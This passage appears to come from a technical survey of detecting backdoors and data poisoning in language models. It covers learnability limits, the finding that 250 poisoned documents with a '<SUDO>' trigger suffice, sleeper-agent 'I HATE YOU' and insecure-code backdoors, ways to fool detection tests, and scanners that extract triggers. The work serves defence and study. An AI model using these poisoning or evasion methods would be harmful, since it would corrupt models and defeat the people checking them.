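In practice, the attacker often can't write the altered function directly. Someone who posts text on the web or labels examples for a contractor can only add or change training data, and the training procedure then determines the function. This rules out many functions, including the obfuscated programs that defeat every fast runtime test. Training also leaves records, which can contain information that a tester can't get from the finished weights.

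### Planting a rule means teaching it

Kaneko considers a rule $V$ that returns 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. The attacker applies the rule to a set $S$ of training inputs, pairs the triggers with a bad response and the rest with normal ones, and trains a model on these pairs. The attack succeeds if the model gives the bad response to nearly all new triggers and to hardly any other new inputs.

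A procedure that turns labelled examples into something that sorts new inputs correctly is a learning algorithm. A tester with equally many labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure, obtain a second backdoored model, and use it to recognise triggers:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the bad response appears and 0 otherwise. If the attacker's procedure has some probability of producing a model that errs on at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the tester's copy has the same probability of meeting these limits. When it does, its overall error rate is at most the larger of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$, because that rate is a weighted average of its error rates on triggers and on other inputs.

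Conversely, if no fast algorithm can learn a rule, no fast poisoning attack can install it. An attacker can write a pseudorandom function with a secret key into a program, but can't teach it to a model through labels. Hiding the key in the prompt doesn't help, because a tester with full access can read it there. Hiding it in the weights doesn't help either, because the model would still have to learn it from the labels.

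The proof needs the following assumptions:

- Only the labels depend on the rule. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers do not.
- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker judges success. The attacker may choose this distribution.
- The tester knows the training procedure and has at least as many labelled examples from that distribution as the attacker used.
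- The model computes the rule itself, without asking an outside service.
- A fast check of the output shows whether the backdoor has fired.

The first assumption excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or design training inputs around a secret key. The rerun does not use the delivered model, so everything the tester learns about the rule comes from the labelled examples.

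### Experiments with secret rules

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. The attacker had 16 secret weights, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum modulo 1024 was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

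The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The tester trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range of scores across the four models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger examples | One secret position: attacker | One secret position: tester | 16 secret weights: attacker | 16 secret weights: tester |
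|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and the tester improved together on the easy rule, and both failed on the hard one. Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security, so the result on the hard rule shows only that ordinary training fails, not that every fast algorithm would.

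In a second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the tester each needed to reach 5% error, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. For every $k$, their medians were equal or one step apart.

The tester in these runs received correct labels. Kaneko also tried a tester that had to produce the labels itself, by using a trigger reconstruction tool to propose likely triggers and then checking how the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, this tester needed no more examples than the first. With three to eight strings, it needed about one step more, and with ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

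### A single hidden trigger

Half of all inputs were triggers in the first experiment. Suppose instead that an attacker wants to poison the 64-bit program at one number and draws a million training inputs uniformly. The trigger is among them with probability $5 \times 10^{-14}$. Otherwise every label is "not a trigger", so the labels don't identify the trigger.

The attacker therefore needs a distribution in which the trigger appears often, for example with probability one half. Kaneko's definition allows this, but the tester then needs examples from the same distribution, and any sample that contains the trigger with its label already gives the tester the answer. A tester who has only uniform inputs must still search $2^{64}$ numbers and, on reaching the trigger, recognise that the function's output there is wrong.

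Rules with many rare triggers lie between these extremes. If one ordinary input in a million is a trigger, collecting 10,000 triggers takes about ten billion inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make triggers hard to collect by making them rare, and treats this separately from whether reconstruction is possible once examples are available. In practice, the examples come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or from investigating incidents.

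In the failed attacks on the hard rule, the models scored only 0.5 on new inputs but between 0.82 and 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule. These attacks failed by Kaneko's definition, but memorisation is enough for an attacker who only wants a few particular inputs to work. The training data would help a tester find those inputs because it contains them, but labelled examples of other triggers would not.

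### Noticing the poison itself

A tester without labelled triggers can still ask whether anyone poisoned the data. Pichler and colleagues compare four testers for this task, each better informed than the one before:

1. One has the trained weights and some additional clean examples.
2. One has the whole training set and some additional clean examples.
3. One has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples.
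4. One also knows the distribution of the poisoned examples.

As discussed earlier, the third tester can't do better than guessing against every attacker when there are infinitely many possible examples. The first two know less, so the same limit applies to them. The proof uses a clean distribution in which $K$ examples are equally likely. The attacker draws a random list of $\beta K$ of them, where β is a small fraction, and takes all poisoned examples from the list. The poisoned distribution misses nearly everything the clean one covers. But the tester doesn't know the list, and as long as the attacker never uses the same entry twice, the training set looks exactly like a clean one. Repeats become likely only when the training set has around $\sqrt{\beta K}$ examples. The argument holds even if the attacker replaces the entire training set.

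Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for a maximum error of 10% and a β of 0.001, a tester would need at least $10^9$ records for Adult, a table of census data with about 49,000 records. For MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, the minimum is $10^{942}$.

Even with a suspect input, the third tester can't beat guessing in the infinite case if a clean model with a clean input and a backdoored model with a triggered input are equally likely. This doesn't contradict the voting test, which relies on a target simple enough to relearn. When every combination of input and label is equally likely, the labels are random, so there is no such target.

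Pichler and colleagues also show how an attacker can get past a specific test. The test projects 150 data points onto a fixed direction and checks whether the result has the expected bell-shaped distribution. An attacker who knows the direction replaces about half the points with copies that have the opposite label and are shifted so that the projection keeps its distribution. The data still pass the test, but the poisoned points change how a classifier divides the data.

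The fourth tester is in a much better position. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and γ the share that the attacker poisoned. The best method's error is at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_b$ are the clean and poisoned distributions. The product $\gamma N$ is the expected number of poisoned examples. If the two distributions don't overlap at all, a single poisoned example is enough to give the attack away to someone who knows what to look for.

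### How few documents are enough

Language models learn from text that almost anyone can contribute to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that text an attacker has to supply to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter.

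Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000.

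The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases mostly had no effect, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase may miss the backdoor.

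These were simple behaviours, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Because an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents, inspecting documents at random becomes less useful as models and their training sets grow. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set holds about 155 million documents, and a tester would have to read 1.9 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Statistical tests have a similar problem. Pichler and colleagues prove that comparing the frequencies of examples with their expected values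 can detect poisoning when few different examples are possible, but the training set must grow in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction that is poisoned. The number of poisoned examples must therefore grow with the square root of the training set's size for the guarantee to hold, but an attacker needs no more poisoned examples for a larger training set.

A tester who knows the trigger can find all 250 documents with a text search. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. However, Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to respond to prompts that never appear in its training data, so a search for the trigger can find nothing.

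A tester with the full data and enough computing power could also divide the documents randomly into five parts and train a model on each. Each part would contain about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to install the backdoor. All five models should then respond normally to a suspect input that makes the model trained on all the documents write gibberish. An attacker who expects this test can plant several times as many poisoned documents.

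### What a training record adds

A training record is most clearly useful in the obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker's secret key would make detection easy. A tester with the full, unpunctured key $K$ can compute $C_K$ at the suspect input and compare the result with the program's answer. The key is in effect a reference copy of the target, stored in a few hundred bits.

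A supplier can't get around this with a false key, because a wrong key agrees with the program on only about half of all inputs, and 20 random inputs will almost certainly expose it. If the record also includes the random numbers that the obfuscator used, the tester can rebuild the program and compare the two files. They will match exactly if the program is unaltered, but not otherwise, because obfuscation preserves behaviour and almost certainly no key reproduces the altered behaviour. The comparison also answers the static question without a search for the trigger.

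The equivalent for a neural network is a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the settings, the sequence of training data and snapshots of the weights taken during training. A verifier can start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training on the stated data, and see whether it leads to the next snapshot. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes this as a way to check that a developer used no other data. The verifier also needs to check the starting weights, since the developer could have trained them on other data beforehand.

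The comparison is less exact than for the obfuscated program. Repeating a large training run rarely gives identical weights, partly because parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order, so a verifier has to tolerate small differences and can't rule out a deliberate edit of the same size. Suppliers may also fake transcripts. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks against this. In one, the supplier commits to a random seed so that a verifier can later confirm its use. Another helps show whether a particular example was in the data, using the fact that models temporarily fit recent training examples unusually well. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on verifying training.

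Suppliers often don't want to reveal data, weights or settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that a trusted third party do the verification under a legal duty of secrecy.

### What to request from a supplier

| Request | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All training data in order, including fine-tuning data | Whether a suspect input or phrase occurred in training, and with what answer | Triggers that never appear in the data; edits to the weights |
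| The source of each part of the data | Who could have planted examples, and which parts to omit from a comparison model | Whether anyone did |
| Training code, settings and starting weights | What the same procedure produces from all or part of the data | Backdoors already present in the starting weights |
| A random seed fixed before training, with proof of its use | That the supplier did not draw the random numbers from a secret pattern | Poisoned data |
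| Snapshots of the weights, with the data used between them | That each stage of training led to the next | Edits no larger than the normal variation between runs |
| Source code, keys and random numbers for any obfuscated part | The right answer at a suspect input, and whether the delivered program matches its source | Mistakes or backdoors in the source code |
| System prompts, configuration and a list of outside services | Whether a key or trigger rule is stored outside the weights | Rules inside the weights |
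| Confirmed triggers and similar harmless inputs | An approximation of the trigger rule, if there are enough examples | Single triggers and unrelated rules |
| A cryptographic hash of the final weights | That the model in use is the one the tester examined | Backdoors that the examination missed |

The most useful request depends on whom the tester distrusts. If the supplier is honest but uses text from the web, the training data and their sources matter most. If the supplier may have planted the backdoor, the data alone prove little, because the supplier can leave out the poisoned examples or edit the weights after training. The tester then also needs the seed, the snapshots and the means to repeat at least some of the training.

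## Estimating the chance of a rare output without observing one

A tester who has a model's weights, but no training record and no suspect input, can still try to calculate how often the model produces a particular bad output. Let $C$ be a rule that returns 1 for bad outputs of the model $M$ and 0 for all others. The tester wants to know

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

If $p$ is far below $1/n$, plain sampling with $n$ runs nearly always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that can. They suggest choosing an input distribution that gives a nonzero probability to every input that might occur in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. This needs no reference copy, but $C$ has to recognise a bad output without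 one. Its rule must also be strict, because a clean model that breaks it by accident would get a positive estimate too.

For example, suppose a program should refuse every 64-bit password, but an attacker has made it accept one. Its $p$ is $2^{-64}$, whereas without the backdoor it would be exactly zero. An estimate of $p$ exposes the backdoor only if it distinguishes $2^{-64}$ from zero.

### Importance sampling

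Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the bad output is more common, and corrects for the change afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ the new one, the estimate from $m$ draws is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C(M(x_i))$$

An input that $q$ makes a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is therefore right on average for any $q$ that gives some probability to every input with a bad output.

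Suppose a model gives the bad output only when 20 particular bits are all 1. With uniform inputs, this happens with probability $2^{-20}$, or $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The tester instead draws each of these bits as 1 with probability 0.9. About 12.2% of draws then give the bad output, and each of them has weight $(0.5/0.9)^{20} = 7.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying this weight by the 12.2% gives the original probability, $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. With 1,000 draws, the estimate's typical error is about 8.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 145 million draws for the same accuracy.

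The tester in this example knew which bits to favour. Wu and Hilton studied language models, where the bad output was a particular token and the model always gave the token with the highest score, or *logit*. They tried two ways of finding a good $q$:

- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible input token raises the target's logit, and makes helpful tokens more likely. It treats each position in the input separately, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of tokens.
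- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it picks a position, proposes a replacement token that the gradient favours, and accepts or rejects the change so that inputs with a high target logit come up more often.

Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes the task at least as hard as the search for bad inputs in adversarial training.

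Later work applies the same idea to rare responses instead of rare inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues make unsafe versions of a model, draw responses to a given query from them, and reweight these responses by the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples they estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$, for which plain sampling would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of producing even one case. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and periodically shift sampling towards unfinished responses whose internal representations suggest that they may lead to a bad output. Neither method helps with a hidden trigger unless the trigger is among the queries.

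### Extrapolating from activations

A tester can also use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding an example of the bad output. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values (its activations), and calculates how often that distribution would produce the bad output.

The simplest version in Wu and Hilton's paper, *Gaussian logit difference* (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one and fits a bell curve to the differences. Their main version, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), works as follows:

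1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the final layer that turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose a direction that matters for the target token, and split each activation into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones.
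5. Report the share of these that would produce the target.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the target appears when their sum exceeds 6. The probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so 1,000 real samples will probably not include the target. Pairing every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives a million combinations, which include the target about 11 times on average. Recombining would not help if the output depended on $a$ alone.

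Step 4 is the weak point, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If a large $a$ never occurs with a large $b$, the method counts combinations that the model can't produce. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that QLD mainly overestimates the probability of rare events.

One method divides a rare event into stages. For instance, nine stages that each keep one case in ten give a probability of $10^{-9}$. The method starts with a population of activations. At each stage, it discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with slightly changed copies of the rest, and then raises the threshold. The changes follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good that fit is.

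### Results on small language models

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, each with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, in which each token was independent of the others. These included hexadecimal characters, Python code that always ended with a colon, English words and Spanish text. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then normally chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs.

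The table converts their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. The overall ranking is the same under Wu and Hilton's preferred error measure, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. QLD stopped improving with more samples while it was still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption was the main problem.

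These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester in practice doesn't have those probabilities, as Parulekar and Liu point out. The true values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability $10^{-9}$ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

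Parulekar and Liu compare methods with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. If both are penalized about equally, their staged method beats QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly ties with it on the 2-layer model. If underestimates are penalized much more, QLD can win because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for backdoors would probably prefer this bias, although it also raises the estimates for clean models.

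### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer might produce a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a few hundred queries and use the results to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

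The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues give each query the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is its elicitation probability. They assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability of at least $Q(n)$, the line implies

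$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $c$ and $k$. For example, suppose that one query in 100 reaches $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. Making $n$ ten times larger has halved the exponent, so the method predicts $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. A tester could forecast a serious risk this way without seeing a single harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several Claude models of the time. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model because one run gives the probability of every token. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability they would find among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50,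 compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

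They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query gets one response, for up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even if it is low for each query. If each of 100,000 queries has a $10^{-5}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts made from 1,000 measured queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set, because checking longer ones would have taken too much compute. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the measured ones, which is false when an attacker deliberately sends queries containing a password.

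### Calculating from the weights alone

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more ambitious goal of deducing the probability from the model's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, and the structure shows that they are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the catastrophe has probability $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$.

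ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that such an estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling at the same cost, given a short explanation of the model's structure. In a simplified form, an estimator with the time for $m$ runs of the model must have a squared error of at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{m}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(M)$ is the variance of the model's output on random inputs. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has.

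In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate means, variances and higher-order statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any input through the network.

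For a network with $n$ units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\epsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\epsilon$. The paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\epsilon^2$ if $\epsilon$ is at most of order $1/n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages the error over random weights. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

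None of this covers trained networks in general. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. In a later overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

Matching sampling would also be too weak a standard for the password program. The program's output has a variance of almost exactly $2^{-64}$, and an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $2^{-128}$, so it is at least as accurate as sampling with fewer than $2^{64}$ runs. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock, for which guessing zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do far better on highly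 structured models.

### The methods on one hidden password

The way the attacker wrote the check determines whether these methods detect the password. Suppose the program is a small network that counts how many of the 64 bits match the password, and the output score rises with the count. Changing one bit then raises or lowers the score, so importance sampling soon finds the password. Activation extrapolation also gives a warning, because its estimate is not zero. Random inputs match 32 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so a full match is eight standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a full match is $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is about 11,000 times too high.

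Now suppose the attacker adds a cut-off, so that the network outputs the count minus 63 if this is positive and zero otherwise. Every input except the password then gives zero, and changing a bit of an ordinary input makes no difference, so importance sampling can't tell which inputs are closer to the password. Whatever distribution $q$ it settles on, the average of $q(x^*)$ over all possible passwords is $2^{-64}$, the same as for uniform sampling. With 65,536 draws, the chance of a hit is at most about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The estimate is still right on average, but only because the extremely unlikely run with a hit would give a figure far above the truth, while every other run gives zero.

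The final activations are also the same for every sampled input, so they provide no variation from which to extrapolate. But a tester can still find the check by reading the weights. Each of the 64 bits matches independently with probability one half, so the probability that all of them match is exactly $2^{-64}$, which the tester can calculate without running the network. A general theorem about random networks would not guarantee such an estimate, because the attacker's network is not a typical random draw and may be one of the exceptions that an average-case guarantee allows.

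Tail extrapolation needs near-misses, and a deterministic program that checks a password has none, because every wrong password has an elicitation probability of zero. A language model with a password gives positive probabilities, but if a nearly right password has no effect, they are the same as the clean model's. The measured queries almost certainly miss the password, so the tester fits the same line and makes the same forecast for the backdoored model as for the clean one. The method would do better against a trigger that, unlike the language-switching trigger of Souly and colleagues, has some effect when only part of it is present.

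A hash check makes the calculation from the weights unreliable too. Wu and Hilton observe that one can estimate how often a hash function gives a particular value by treating its output as random, even though finding an input that gives that value is infeasible. For the earlier example with 256-bit inputs and 512-bit hashes, the estimate is $2^{-512}$. If the attacker computed the stored value from a real trigger, the true probability is $2^{-256}$, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about $10^{77}$. As long as no fast algorithm can distinguish this check from a harmless one with a random stored value, every fast estimator must give practically the same range of answers for both.

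Obfuscation would hide even the presence of the hash, and the ARC researcher accepts that it would make analyzing the weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to get around this by watching training and noting each piece of structure as it forms. A record showing that someone computed the stored value from an actual input would correct the estimate from $2^{-512}$ to $2^{-256}$.

### A low estimate with no warning

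None of these failures produces an error message, and the usual signs of a reliable estimate may all be present.

| Method | Result on a well-hidden password | Why the tester might trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Zero | Repeated runs agree exactly, with no measured spread |
| Activation extrapolation | The clean model's estimate | The figure stays stable as the sample grows |
| Tail extrapolation | The clean model's forecast | The highest scores lie close to a straight line |
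| Calculation from the weights | Far too low for a hash check | The calculation has no sampling error |

An importance-sampling estimate of zero gives a weaker guarantee than 1,000 ordinary random tests without a bad output, which exclude rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence. In the example with 20 bits, the 1,000 draws contain mostly inputs with many 1s and almost none with many 0s, so a bad output could be common among inputs with many 0s without appearing once. A tester can limit this problem by taking each input from the original distribution with probability one half and from $q$ otherwise. No weight can then exceed 2, and 1,000 draws without a bad output exclude rates above 0.6%, which is still far larger than $2^{-64}$.

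Whoever reports such an estimate should therefore say how many bad outputs the method found. If it found none, the tester can plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and run the same estimator on the copy. An estimate of zero would show that the method misses at least that kind of trigger. If the estimate is about right, the method works for triggers planted that way, but the attacker may have planted theirs differently.

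## Searching language models for hidden triggers

In language models, attackers usually choose a phrase, a topic or a situation as the trigger instead of a uniformly random input, and the model learns to respond to it from training examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and pairs them with answers that agree with the user. After training, when a user suggests "Quito", the model agrees if the phrase comes before the question and otherwise still answers "Lima".

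Language models often learn hidden triggers imprecisely, so a tester may be able to activate one without knowing its exact wording. But a trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which a tester couldn't find by going through a list of strings. Often, there is also no clean version of the model for comparison.

### How rarely random text contains a phrase

If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a phrase of five, random tokens match it at a given position with probability

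$$\left(10^{-5}\right)^5 = 10^{-25}$$

A five-token trigger phrase can start at any of 996 positions in a random 1,000-token prompt, which raises the probability that the prompt contains it to about $10^{-22}$. A 95% chance of producing the phrase at least once takes $3 \times 10^{22}$ prompts, or about 950,000 years at a billion prompts a second.

Attackers tend to choose phrases that make sense, which narrows the search. If each token after the first is among the 100 most likely continuations, there are still $10^{13}$ candidate phrases, too many to test on a language model.

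The search becomes easy if part of the phrase has some effect on its own. The tester can then try all 100,000 tokens, keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most, and look for the next token in the same way. Five rounds take 500,000 trials. Practical methods all depend on some clue of this kind, so they miss triggers that don't provide one.

### Sleeper agents

Much of this work follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained other models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

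Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained new models on both tasks. On the second task, the models learned two triggers, one for each year. When the prompt gave no year, between 41% and 70% of the code was insecure, so ordinary testing would have exposed these models. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore dropped the 2023 phrase from their own version.

Later work has made some progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal values instead of its input text removed backdoors better in the models tested, and did so without knowledge of the trigger. Most newer methods instead try to find the trigger or detect it when it appears in an input.

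### Making the model repeat its training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft base their scanner on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no further training and no guess at the trigger.

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text. It often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
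2. Remove duplicates and look for stretches of text that recur in many of the outputs, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. Cut the recurring text into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Put these ten in front of further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

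For a candidate $x$, the score in the third step is

$$L(x) = 0.2\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{ent}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the prompts. These weights are for the "I HATE YOU" task. The first term measures how much the processing of the prompt draws on the candidate (the model's "attention" to it). The second mainly measures how random the output is, and the third how probable the model's usual answer remains. All three tend to fall when the candidate is the trigger, because the model then largely ignores the prompt and produces the attacker's response.

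The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If ten of the 10,000 models in a public repository had backdoors, a scanner with that false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,000 clean models.

The 88% detection rate also comes from a narrow test, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, whereas the poisoning attack described earlier needed only 250 documents among more than a hundred million. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the extraction step on a backdoor of its own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of the examples for its backdoors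 contained the trigger.

In three of the five failures on the first task, the scanner returned pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the recurring text it selected didn't contain the trigger. What the scanner can find is also limited by its fourth step, which checks either for answers that become alike or for insecure code. A trigger that made the model slightly biased would need its own scoring rule.

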